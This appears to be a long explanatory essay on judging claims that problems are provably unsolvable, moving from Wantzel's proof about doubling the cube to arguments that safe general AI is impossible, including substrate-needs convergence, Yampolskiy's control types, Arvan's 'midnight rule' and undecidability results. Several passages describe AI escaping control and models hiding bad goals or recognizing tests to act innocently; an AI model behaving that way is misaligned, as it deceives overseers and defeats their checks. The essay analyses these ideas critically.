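# Evaluating expert claims that a hard problem is provably unsolvable

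## What it means to say a problem is provably unsolvable

An impossibility theorem is a proved statement that no method of a specified kind achieves a specified goal. The oldest come from Greek geometry. Logic and computer science added many more, beginning with the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing in the 1930s. Some researchers now argue that making advanced artificial intelligence safe is impossible in the same sense.

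A problem is provably unsolvable if there is a proof that no method of a given kind, even one nobody has thought of yet, can solve it. This is a much stronger claim than that the problem is unsolved, which means only that people have tried and nobody has yet succeeded. Failed attempts, however many, cannot establish the stronger claim; that takes a proof, which reasons from premises in steps that others can check one by one. The premises are everything the proof assumes, including assumptions left unstated in its definitions.

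A short proof can rule out infinitely many attempts at once. One example is the proof that no whole number has a square that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. In *Mathematical Impossibility in History and in the Classroom* (2011), the historian of mathematics Jesper Lützen recalls that a colleague used this example on amateurs who believed they had squared the circle. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 leave remainders 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. This suggests a pattern, but checking a million more squares would still leave the next one open. The proof covers every whole number because each is either even, of the form 2n, or odd, of the form 2n + 1. The square of 2n is 4n², which leaves remainder 0, and the square of 2n + 1 is 4(n² + n) + 1, which leaves remainder 1.

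### Five different claims of impossibility

That result about remainders is an unconditional theorem. Its proof uses only the ordinary rules of arithmetic, and the only way to overturn it is to find a mistake in the proof. People also use "impossible" for four weaker claims.

A conditional result has the form "if assumption A holds, the problem is hard", where A is unproved. Henri Poincaré stated a famous impossibility in geometry this way in 1902. For centuries mathematicians had tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. Poincaré argued that if Euclidean geometry contains no contradiction, then neither does a geometry in which the postulate fails, so no such derivation exists. Few people worry that Euclidean geometry might contain a contradiction, but the assumptions behind many hardness results in computer science are much less secure.

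An engineer who rejects a design for a perpetual motion machine is relying on physical law, so Lützen's *A History of Mathematical Impossibility* treats such machines in a separate chapter on physics. The calculation from the law to the conclusion may be as strict as any in mathematics, but the law itself rests on observation. The conclusion is therefore as secure as the evidence for the law, which is very strong for the conservation of energy.

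Informal arguments use ordinary language, and their terms and steps are too loose to check mechanically. In 1637 René Descartes gave one for why circles cannot solve two Greek problems, doubling a cube and trisecting an angle. He argued that each problem asks for two new points between two given ends, and that a circle can supply only one because its curvature depends on a simple relation between the centre and the circumference. His conclusion was right, but it is hard to say how anyone would check the step from "a simple relation" to "only one point", and a reader in 1637 had little to go on beyond Descartes's reputation.

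A long run of failed attempts is the weakest ground for calling a problem unsolvable. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of the prime numbers in 1859. By May 2026 its reputation was so forbidding that *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) described a million-dollar problem that hardly anyone was working on. Six months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the help of the company's AI model Claude, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The 167 years of failure meant only that the problem was hard. Doubling the cube had defeated people for much longer, and those failures did reflect an impossibility. A record of failed attempts is therefore not enough to establish whether a problem is impossible or only hard.

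Lists of impossibility results sometimes mix these grades. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected several dozen results that they thought relevant to the field, but they marked each as proven, unproven or proven without rigour. Their table includes both Arrow's theorem about voting systems, which has been proved, and Goodhart's law, the unproved maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They also found that some of the theorems were too specific or had implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

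### Doubling the cube

The Greek problem of doubling the cube is a good standard for comparison because the proof that it is unsolvable is short enough to give in full. If a cube has an edge of length 1, a cube with twice its volume has an edge of length ∛2, about 1.26. The task is therefore to start with a segment of length 1 and draw one of length exactly ∛2.

The tools are an unmarked ruler and a compass. One may use them only to draw a straight line through two given points or a circle with a given centre and radius. Any point where these lines and circles cross counts as a new given point. The construction must end after finitely many steps. Pierre Wantzel published the first proof that the task is impossible in 1837. Math Scholar's *Simple proofs*, a series of posts on a mathematics blog, gives a modern version that requires little beyond school algebra.

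The proof begins by turning the geometry into equations. The starting segment runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0), each line becomes a linear equation, and each circle becomes a quadratic one. Arithmetic is enough to find the point where two lines cross. To find where a line crosses a circle, we substitute one equation into the other and solve the resulting quadratic, which takes arithmetic and one square root. Two circles reduce to the case of a line and a circle, because subtracting one equation from the other cancels the squared terms and leaves the equation of a line. Every length that ruler and compass can produce therefore comes from the number 1 by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots.

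We next measure how complicated such numbers can become. The minimal polynomial of a number is the polynomial of lowest degree, with rational coefficients, that has the number as a root, and the degree of that polynomial is called the degree of the number. The minimal polynomial of √2 is x² − 2, so √2 has degree 2. If we add √2 to the rational numbers, every number we can reach by arithmetic has the form a + b√2, with a and b rational, so specifying one takes two rational coefficients. If we also add √3, the numbers have the form s + t√3, where s and t are each of the form a + b√2, so specifying one takes four. Each added square root that is not already in the system doubles the count, so after m of them, specifying a number takes 2ᵐ coefficients.

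Suppose that system contains a number of degree d. Arithmetic on this number alone generates a smaller system, in which each number takes d rational coefficients to write. Each number in the large system takes k coefficients from the smaller one, for some whole number k, and each of those takes d rational coefficients, so d × k = 2ᵐ. Only powers of 2 divide a power of 2, so d must be a power of 2. This is Wantzel's theorem, that the minimal polynomial of a constructible length has a degree that is a power of 2.

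We still need the degree of ∛2, which is a root of x³ − 2. If this cubic split into factors of lower degree with rational coefficients, one factor would have degree 1, so the cubic would have a rational root p/q in lowest terms. Then p³ = 2q³. Any prime that divides q would also divide p, which is impossible in lowest terms, so q is 1 and p is a whole number whose cube is 2. No such number exists, since 1³ = 1 and 2³ = 8. The cubic is therefore irreducible, and ∛2 has degree 3. Since 3 is not a power of 2, no construction with ruler and compass can double the cube.

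The proof shows that all constructions, however long or ingenious, share a property that the target lacks, so nobody has to check them individually. This works only because the problem specifies exactly what is allowed. If the rules had permitted "any reasonable drawing instrument", it would have been impossible to translate the constructions into square roots. The goal is also exact, and the theorem rules out only the exact length. Ruler and compass can easily produce a segment of length 1.26, and a cube with that edge has a volume of 2.000376, which is accurate enough for carpentry.

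### Changing the tools

The same method proves that no single ruler-and-compass procedure can trisect every angle. One angle that cannot be trisected is enough to prove this, and 60 degrees is such an angle. If ruler and compass could trisect it, they could also construct the cosine of 20 degrees. That number is a root of 8x³ − 6x − 1, another irreducible cubic, so it also has degree 3 and cannot be constructed. A right angle can be trisected, because an angle of 30 degrees is constructible. Worst-case results like this one establish that no method works in some cases, but not how common those cases are.

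Yet Archimedes could trisect any angle by putting two marks on the ruler. Draw a circle centered on the corner O of the angle, crossing its sides at A and B. Extend the line AO beyond O and out of the circle. Mark two points, C and D, on the ruler one radius apart. Keeping the ruler's edge on B, slide it until C falls on the extended line and D falls on the circle between C and B. The angle at C is one third of the angle AOB.

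The proof uses two isosceles triangles. CD and DO both equal the radius, so the angles at C and O in triangle CDO are equal; call each one φ. Angle ODB is an exterior angle of that triangle, so it equals their sum, 2φ. OD and OB are both radii, so the angle at B in triangle ODB is also 2φ. AOB is an exterior angle of triangle COB, so it equals φ + 2φ, or 3φ.

This works even for 60 degrees, an angle that ruler and compass cannot trisect, without contradicting Wantzel's theorem. The theorem covers only constructions that amount to solving quadratic equations. Sliding a marked ruler into place, which the Greeks called *neusis*, is not one of the permitted steps and amounts to solving a cubic. Lützen thinks the point amateurs most often miss is that a mathematical impossibility theorem rules out one type of method within one well-defined framework, and that mathematicians readily leave the framework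 when it suits them. For example, the equation x² + 1 = 0 has no solution among the real numbers, so they extended the number system to one in which it has two.

### A proof that nobody wanted

Mathematicians believed in these impossibilities long before anyone could prove them. Around 340 AD, Pappus of Alexandria showed how to solve both problems with conic sections and declared that ruler and compass could not do it. He mocked a colleague who had tried, but apparently did not realize that his own declaration needed a proof. In the eighteenth century, Jean Étienne Montucla wrote in his history of mathematics that the proof existed, but his own version simply asserted that the cubics were irreducible. The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining purported solutions in 1775. In 1801, Carl Friedrich Gauss stated which regular polygons can be constructed with ruler and compass and claimed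 he could prove that no others were possible, but left out the proof, supposedly to save space. His claim implies that a 120-degree angle cannot be trisected, because trisecting it would yield a regular nine-sided polygon, which is not among those he allowed.

Wantzel was still an engineering student when he supplied the missing argument. It appeared in one of the two leading mathematics journals of the day but was then almost forgotten. For *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?* (2009), Lützen searched the nineteenth-century literature on the classical problems and found a single reference to it, in a Danish doctoral thesis of 1871. General histories began to credit Wantzel only in the 1930s.

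Wantzel's obscurity may explain some of the neglect, as may the impression that the matter was already settled, but Lützen gives most weight to how mathematicians of the time saw their work. Their job was to find solutions, and a solution to a construction problem was a construction. They saw a proof that none exists as a remark about mathematics, useful at best for saving people's time. This attitude shifted over the following decades. Niels Henrik Abel had urged his colleagues to ask first whether a solution exists, a question that has an answer either way. Ferdinand Lindemann won immediate acclaim in 1882 for proving that the circle cannot be squared, and by 1900 David Hilbert counted a proof of impossibility as a full solution.

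Wantzel's paper also had a gap. He built his polynomial by multiplying together the alternatives given by each quadratic, which doubles the degree every time, and then concluded that the result was irreducible. That does not follow if the polynomial has repeated roots, because it could then be a power of a smaller polynomial. The theorem is still true, because the smaller polynomial's degree must also be a power of 2. Julius Petersen, who wrote that Danish thesis, showed this in an algebra book of 1877. The mathematician Robin Hartshorne drew attention to the gap around 2000 and could find nobody who had noticed it before him.

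Software can now catch errors of that sort. A proof assistant checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines for the proof assistant Lean, building on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. A day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The programs could not confirm that the formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis, so experts in number theory carefully vetted the statement.

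### The case of general AI

The current dispute over impossibility concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend. Containment means guaranteeing that a system cannot cause a specified harm, whatever its goals. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that controlling advanced AI would require solving sub-problems already known to be unsolvable, so anyone who succeeded would disprove several established results. Some of those results concern undecidable questions, which are yes-or-no questions about infinitely many cases that no single procedure can answer correctly every time.

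The form of the argument is valid, because a task that really requires an impossible step is itself impossible. But the argument may not be as conclusive as Wantzel's theorem. The survey Yampolskiy wrote a year later with Mario Brcic lists the uncontrollability of AI as proven, but not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions". Brcic and Yampolskiy also chose to keep their definitions at the level of what they call "lawyerese". They define alignment as a state in which every member of a group of systems gains at least as much from working together as it would if some of them acted selfishly. This is a reasonable idea from game theory, but it is quite different from systems doing what people intend.

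AGI is no easier to define. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) calls the term "frustratingly nebulous" and proposes that an AGI must match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, as measured by the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to any such standard because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools that "human level" picks out no definite point, and because nobody has agreed on which tasks to count or how to combine the scores. Anyone trying to prove that AGI can or cannot be aligned must first choose one definition of "AGI" and one of "aligned", and the theorem will hold only for those definitions.

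## The argument that safe general AI is impossible

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, believes it is already settled that AGI cannot stay safe for people in the long term, whoever builds it and whatever goals they give it. Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from Landry, has spent years restating it in plainer language. Their standard of safety is very low. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen counts AGI as safe if the changes it makes to conditions on Earth stay within the range that people need to survive, even if it does not do what anyone intends. "Long term" means forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice.

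But Landry and Ellen's definition of AGI is unusually demanding. They mean machinery that learns, modifies itself and maintains all its own parts, which is closer to an automated economy than to a chatbot. *Limits to Control*, a later page that Ellen edited, uses the term "fully autonomous AI" for any assembly of artificial components that keeps itself going without humans or other organic life. An AI that could do all human intellectual work but relied on people to run its power stations would not qualify.

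### Machinery with needs of its own

The argument starts from the fact that every physical part eventually fails. Machinery that maintains itself must therefore make replacements, which means running the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that supply them. This work needs conditions that people cannot survive. Human bodies depend on continuous chemical reactions near room temperature. Hardware is useful because its materials hardly react at such temperatures, so shaping them takes extreme heat and harsh chemicals. Landry and Ellen add that machines do well with little oxygen or water.

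The machinery also keeps changing as it learns new code and builds new hardware. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help similar parts get made and maintained, and those variants become more common. This is natural selection, and it doesn't require the machines to have goals. Ellen compares it to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that removes a rat's fear of the smell of cats. A cat then eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces in the cat. The parasite has no plan, yet the far more intelligent rat cannot stop it. Ellen calls the process in machines substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the machines' physical material.

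Landry and Ellen think that even a well-designed AGI could not detect and prevent this process. To control anything, a system must detect effects, model them, compare them with a target and correct them. But the control system's own components also have side effects, and adding monitors creates more side effects to monitor, so the control system only ever tracks a small part of what the whole machinery does. In a chaotic environment, a small undetected effect can grow into a large one, and some effects will spread between detection and correction. Ellen does not expect greater intelligence to help, because a more capable system has more components that interact in more ways.

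On this view, industry's need for human workers protects people today. A chip factory that poisoned its workers would soon have no one to run it, and it also depends on miners, builders and power workers across several continents. Once machines do all of that work, this protection disappears, and only the inadequate control system is left. Conditions on Earth then gradually shift to suit machines rather than people, until everyone is dead. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

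Landry and Ellen's argument does not depend on an AI's goals, unlike most warnings about AI, which concern systems with the wrong goals. If the argument is sound, even perfect alignment at the start would only delay human extinction.

### Whether the failures add up

The weakest step is the one about control. Factories have failures all the time, but these do not accumulate until everyone in the building is dead, because people and automated systems notice and correct them. Ellen replies that factories are safe largely because the human economy forces them to be, and that AGI would remove that force. This explains why economic pressure would disappear, but not why error correction would fail. Landry and Ellen would need to show that no control system can prevent the lethal effects, which does not follow from their claim that no control system can track every effect.

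A thermostat shows how control can be imperfect but sufficient. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes a passage from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, about regulators that respond only to error. A thermostat of this kind can't detect an open window until the room cools. If it held the temperature perfectly constant, it would receive no information at all, and so could not hold the temperature constant. Perfect control is therefore impossible for it, yet the room can stay within a degree of the target all winter. Ellen's standard of safety is also a range, and conditions only have to stay inside it. Ellen accepts that the question is whether the control available is at least as great as the control needed, but argues that people depend on countless conditions besides temperature, and that built-in sensors would miss many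 of them. That may be right, but it is a claim about how large the danger is relative to the safeguards, and nobody has measured either.

Selection also needs variants, and digital copying can make accidental ones extremely rare. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance p of flipping between checks, independently of the others. If the system keeps three copies and uses the majority value, that value is wrong only when at least two copies flip, which has a probability of 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a trillion. With five copies, at least three must flip, and the probability falls to about 10p³, or one in a hundred quadrillion. A designer could in principle make it very unlikely that a design ever changed by accident.

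Ellen has a good argument that error-correcting codes are not enough. They work for bits because the other copies show what a bit should be. There is no such reference for whether a new circuit, copied perfectly, will have harmful effects in ten years. Each higher level of a system also brings new kinds of error that are harder to define. But her argument does not show that harmful variants would win against a system that copies its designs faithfully and tests new ones before adopting them.

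People might also change what selection favours. Dan Hendrycks, who also sees natural selection among AI systems as a danger, suggests designing their motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation. Ellen thinks such constraints would not last, because they benefit people at the machinery's expense and variants without them would spread. Critics have offered India's cows as a counterexample, since the Hindu majority has never accepted eating them, although the meat would be useful. The custom may partly make up for the lost meat, since a family with no pasture can let its cow graze on other people's land. Ellen objects that people are not AGI, so an analogy with human society is no guide. Her objection is fair, but it applies equally to an analogy with rats and parasites.

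Over a long time span, a small recurring risk becomes a near certainty if it stays constant, but not if it shrinks fast enough. With a constant risk of 1% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and it falls towards zero as the centuries go on. But suppose the risk is zero in the first century, 1/4 in the second, 1/9 in the third and 1/n² in the nth. The chance of surviving N centuries is then (N + 1)/(2N), which never drops below one half. The argument contains no reason why the risk could not shrink fast enough.

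It is also not logically necessary that the machines would ruin the Earth, since they could, for example, move their heavy industry elsewhere in the solar system. Ellen answers that leaving would take a lot of resources, so some variants would stay, and those would be enough to kill everyone. This is plausible for a loose population of machines but much less plausible for a single AI that could control its own parts. Ellen disputes the premise of such an AI, because changing machinery need not act as one agent with consistent preferences. One critic concluded that the argument makes building AGI look unwise but does not show that safety is impossible in principle. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development. Perhaps it would, but establishing practical unsolvability requires estimates of how likely each step is, and Landry and Ellen mostly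 offer reasons why each step could happen.

### The hashiness model

Landry wrote the argument in his own notation, which led some readers to dismiss it as crankery. Ellen wanted a version that other researchers could check. In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, Ellen asked for help constructing one and acknowledged that no theorem in mathematical notation had yet proved AGI uncontainable from empirically sound premises. The model came out of five conversations between Landry and Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future. Explaining it to Sandberg took eight hours.

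The name comes from hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that a tiny change in it produces an unrelated output. Sandberg proposed representing both the AGI and the control system meant to keep it aligned as functions of binary digits. The functions vary in how large a circuit is needed to compute them and in how "hashy" they are, meaning how much they mix information. The aim is to find out when a control system can keep the AGI's output within a desired set.

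A toy example shows why mixing matters. Suppose an AGI takes in 100 random bits and outputs 1 if the result is lethal and 0 if it is harmless. If the output equals the first bit, a control system can predict it by reading that bit. But if the output is 1 whenever the input has an odd number of 1s, a control system that reads 99 bits does no better than chance, because the unread bit decides the outcome. A system that can read all 100 bits can easily count them, which is why Sandberg's model also includes circuit size. A function may need a circuit so large that a smaller control system could not compute it even with the whole input available.

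It seems quite possible to prove a theorem of this kind. Applying it to the world would be harder, because someone would have to show that real AGI mixes information as thoroughly as the theorem assumes in matters of human survival. Engineers usually try to build systems in which small changes have small effects, so that pressing a car's brake slightly harder slows it slightly more. A control system also does not need to predict the result of every action if it can block the ones it cannot predict. It is unclear how much blocking would help, since machinery that maintains itself cannot block every action.

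Remmelt Ellen planned to have at least one paper drafted by April, and a mathematician from outside AI safety was to begin separate work in December. No paper containing the promised theorem appears to have come out, so Landry's case remains an informal argument. The *Limits to Control Workshop* took up the subject at the University of Louisville in June 2025, with Landry, Sandberg and Yampolskiy listed as participants. Its announcement called it "a hypothesis" that people can keep enough control over AI, a much more cautious position than Landry's. A month later, Ellen's *Limits to Control* still described impossibility theorems as something the field was "aiming to discover and verify".

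### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy bases his argument on what it means to control something. He asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own, focusing on the hardest case, an AI far more capable than people that keeps improving itself. He distinguishes four types of control and argues that none can provide both safety and control with 100% certainty.

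Yampolskiy illustrates four kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout. Yampolskiy also considers merging people with machines, but he expects the human brain to become a bottleneck that the combined system eventually drops.

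Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a single order, "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. He compares this to the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and to the self-referring sentence in Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

The paradox depends on the order referring to itself. Obeying "Disobey this order" would be the same as not obeying it. This proves that no system can obey every order if people are able to give this one. "Disobey my next order" doesn't create the paradox. Neither does "disobey my orders", which Yampolskiy gives as a longer version, if it means all of them, because the AI can fail to carry it out by obeying some other order.

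But the theorem has nothing to do with AI. A soldier cannot comply with "Disobey this order" either, and that doesn't show that armies are uncontrollable. The order also puts no one in danger, since the AI can answer that it makes no sense and wait for another. Yampolskiy contrasts it with "draw a four-sided triangle", an order that merely cannot be fulfilled, but in both cases the fault is in the order, and no machine could do better. Elsewhere in the same paper, he grants that a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable and safe. Adding a box for typing orders would make the paradox apply to that program too, but the program would be as harmless as before. People who want explicit control want an AI that carries out every order it is possible to carry out, and "Disobey!" is no evidence that such an AI is impossible.

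Yampolskiy's better argument is that people are not safe either, and some will order an AI to do harm. If it obeys, it is unsafe, and if it refuses, they are not in full control of it. This is valid given his definitions. The same conflict exists with cars, where the usual answer is to accept slightly less safety and slightly less control, for example by fitting brakes that intervene when the driver is about to hit someone. Yampolskiy rejects this answer for advanced AI because, where human existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

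He also reprints a claim, which its author presented as a theorem, that nobody can keep every AI in the world safe. The reasoning is that anyone could take a program known to be safe, strip out the safeguards and distribute the result. That is a serious worry about what people will do to AI systems, but the argument starts with a safe AI, so it can hardly show that safe AI is impossible.

Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is aimed at a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Yampolskiy argues that the wishes of this improved humanity would be so foreign to us that carrying them out would amount to replacing us. The improved humans might adopt antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, and choose to go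 extinct. He calls this likely but gives little reason to think so. He adds that an adviser who shared our values would not be very useful. That is a mistake, because an adviser can share our values and know more than we do. A harbour pilot shares the captain's aim of arriving safely, and is useful because the pilot knows the local rocks.

Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes, and Yampolskiy says only that each trades some control for some safety without guaranteeing either. He then concedes that by giving up some capability, people might reach an equilibrium at which an AI is very beneficial and presents "only a limited degree of risk". Many people would call such a system safe. Yampolskiy does not, because a mistake with a superintelligence could be the last one anybody makes. That is a reason to demand a very low risk, but we can't work out how low the risk could be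 from an argument against 100% certainty.

In *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, Rudnick (2019) tries to argue without using any facts about AI systems. The argument is that a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human, and anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do must be at least as intelligent as it is, so no human can limit one. The reasoning is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on the premise about limits. That premise is false as a general rule, and Rudnick mentions a counterexample, the fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which makes an infected ant bite a leaf where the fungus can grow and spread. Rudnick responds by restricting the premise to superintelligences. Nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, so no known counterexample applies to the restricted premise, but it nearly restates the conclusion it is supposed to support.

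### The model that changes at midnight

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, bases his argument on what people can know about an AI. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion essay for Scientific American, he calls alignment "a fool's errand". He is writing about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can face an endless number of situations, but researchers can test only a limited number of them. For instance, they have never been able to test how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity, because no model has had that power.

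Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Both rules fit all the evidence anyone could collect before then, so no amount of testing could distinguish them in time. The date has now passed, but any later date would serve the argument equally well.

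In the Scientific American essay, Arvan refers six times to his proof of this, published in *AI & Society*. He states in the article's abstract that reliably aligning a language model is "provably impossible", but he builds his argument from four famous problems in philosophy. One is Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction. Something is "grue" if it is green when examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so why expect the next one to be green? Another is Saul Kripke's puzzle about rules, drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which any finite list of sums fits endlessly many rules that a person might mean by "plus". The other two are the underdetermination of theories by evidence and the dependence of observation on theory.

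The argument as a whole is informal, but it contains a small proof. Given any finite set of tests and a rule that passes them all, one can change what the rule requires in a single situation that the tests leave out. The new rule passes the same tests, so they cannot exclude it. Arvan's conclusion also requires showing that if tests cannot exclude a rule, nobody can reliably infer which rule the model has learned. That step depends on what "reliably" means, and it is not mathematical.

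Arvan also uses mathematical terms loosely. He writes that users could give ChatGPT an "uncountably large" number of prompts. A prompt is a finite string of characters from a finite set, so the possible prompts are mathematically countable, and if their length is limited, their number is finite. His argument only requires that there be too many prompts to test, and there are still far too many.

The main problem with the argument is that it proves too much, because finite evidence fits endlessly many rules about anything, including whether bread will still be nourishing tomorrow. Arvan recommends dealing with AI as we deal with people, through police, military and social practices that encourage good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But the evidence that deterrence works is also finite, and it fits a rule under which deterrence stops working next week. If experience can justify relying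 on deterrence, it can also justify relying, to some degree, on tests of a model.

Arvan's reply is that a model may behave differently because someone is testing it. An emerald has no goals that staying green until a certain date would serve, but a model with bad goals would do best to hide them until it was powerful enough to act on them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* reports evidence of something like this, a 2025 finding by Schoen and colleagues that AI systems could recognize tests and act innocently to pass ones they would otherwise fail. This is the strongest part of Arvan's case, but the endless supply of alternative rules doesn't strengthen it. The evidence comes from experiments on particular models, and researchers can study how often the behaviour occurs and what reduces it.

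Being completely unable to check whether a model is aligned would not make alignment impossible. "Tell people the truth" is one of the rules that fit the data, so a model might have learned exactly that rule. In the journal abstract, Arvan tries to close this gap in his argument by claiming that misalignment is always vastly more probable, because misaligned rules always vastly outnumber aligned ones.

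But the number of possibilities does not determine their probabilities. If the honest rule has a probability of 90%, the first dishonest rule 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, halving each time, then the infinitely many dishonest rules have a combined probability of 10%. The real probabilities depend on which rules training tends to produce. Training seems to favour simple rules, and a rule that changes at midnight on an arbitrary date is more complicated than the same rule without the change. That is only mildly reassuring, because "say whatever the testers reward" is also simple and can pass the same tests as honesty.

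## Undecidability theorems about AI and what they leave open

Landry, Yampolskiy and Arvan argue mostly in words, but other researchers start from a theorem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop. These researchers argue that if we cannot predict this about programs in general, we cannot check that an AI will never do harm. Nobody disputes Turing's theorem, and a short proof does extend it from stopping to doing harm. Researchers disagree about how much this implies for the AI systems that people actually build.

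### From stopping to doing harm

The halting problem is to decide, given any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. A program that adds two numbers stops almost at once, while one that keeps adding 1 to a counter never stops. Running a program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

Suppose a program D could always determine, in finitely many steps, whether a given program stops on a given input. We could use D to build another program, G, that takes a program's code as input and uses D to check whether that program would stop when run on its own code. G loops forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. If we run G on its own code, D's output about G is therefore wrong in both cases. This contradicts the assumption that D is always right, so D cannot exist.

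*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the halting problem to prove a result about harm. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program that runs M on w and then does harm. The new program runs M internally, so nothing M does has any effect outside. It therefore does harm if M halts on w, and otherwise never reaches the harmful step. Anyone with a checker that sorted all programs into harmful and safe could find out whether M halts on w by giving it this new program. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

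Alfonseca and colleagues connect undecidability to AI by assuming that a superintelligence would contain a program able to run everything a universal Turing machine can run. A universal Turing machine is Turing's mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Strict containment would then require simulating the superintelligence's program in advance, which is infeasible.

The result about harm extends to every property that depends only on what a program does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, and not on how its code is written. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof. Suppose that a program that never answers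 anything lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property.) Let Q be a program that has the property. Given a program M and an input w, we can build a new program that first runs M on w internally and then treats its own input as Q would. If M halts on w, the new program behaves like Q and has the property. If M does not halt, the new program never answers and lacks it. A procedure for deciding whether programs have the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

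Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. Anyone can check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, or whether it contains an instruction for opening a network connection. If a program has no such instruction and no way of acquiring one, it will never open a connection, so an easy check of the code can sometimes guarantee something about behaviour.

In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy group impossibility results by how they work: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. They place undecidability under deduction and conclude that results of this kind rule out 100% guarantees of security, but that depends on what is being guaranteed.

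### Every program, this program, any program

Rice's theorem establishes that no procedure judges every program correctly. It does not imply that nobody can judge a particular program, such as an AI system that a company is about to release, or that nobody can build a safe program. Both inferences are easy mistakes to make.

A two-instruction program that loads the number 5 into memory and then returns it is harmless, and anyone who reads it can see that. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out building such a program or recognizing that it is safe. There are infinitely many programs like it, one for each number, and Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses them to show that a checker can handle an infinite class of programs without errors.

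Undecidability theorems concern infinitely many programs at once, so they cannot apply to a single program. Any one program is either harmful or safe, so either a checker that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "safe" is right about it, even if we don't know which.

For some programs, nobody can currently tell whether they are safe. Pérez-Acle describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture either. The program is only a few lines long and easy to read, but we can't judge its safety today because of this one open question in number theory. A proof of the conjecture would also prove that the program is safe.

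In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They stress that this result is about arbitrary AIs. A designer who starts with a few components that provably behave well, and combines them only in ways that preserve this, can still build infinitely many systems that provably behave well. Similarly, engineers can design a bridge that will carry traffic without being able to predict whether an arbitrary heap of steel would.

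People want to know whether a program can be orderly enough to verify and also powerful enough to be worth building, unlike one that only returns the number 5. Rice's theorem alone cannot settle this because it has no premise about how powerful a program is. To conclude that safe AGI is impossible, one needs a further premise, for example that a sufficiently capable system must be as hard to predict as programs in general.

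### Real computers are finite

The halting problem concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with m bits of memory can be in only 2ᵐ states. If it is still running after 2ᵐ steps, it must have repeated a state, and because each state always leads to the same next one, it will loop forever. Whether it halts is therefore decidable. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that the undecidability result does not strictly cover today's language models, because they have a fixed limit on how much text they can take in at once and store numbers with finite precision.

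But a decidable question can still be infeasible to answer. A machine with 300 bits of memory, less than a short text message takes up, has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, too many to check one by one. For finite systems, the relevant theorems are about how long checking takes.

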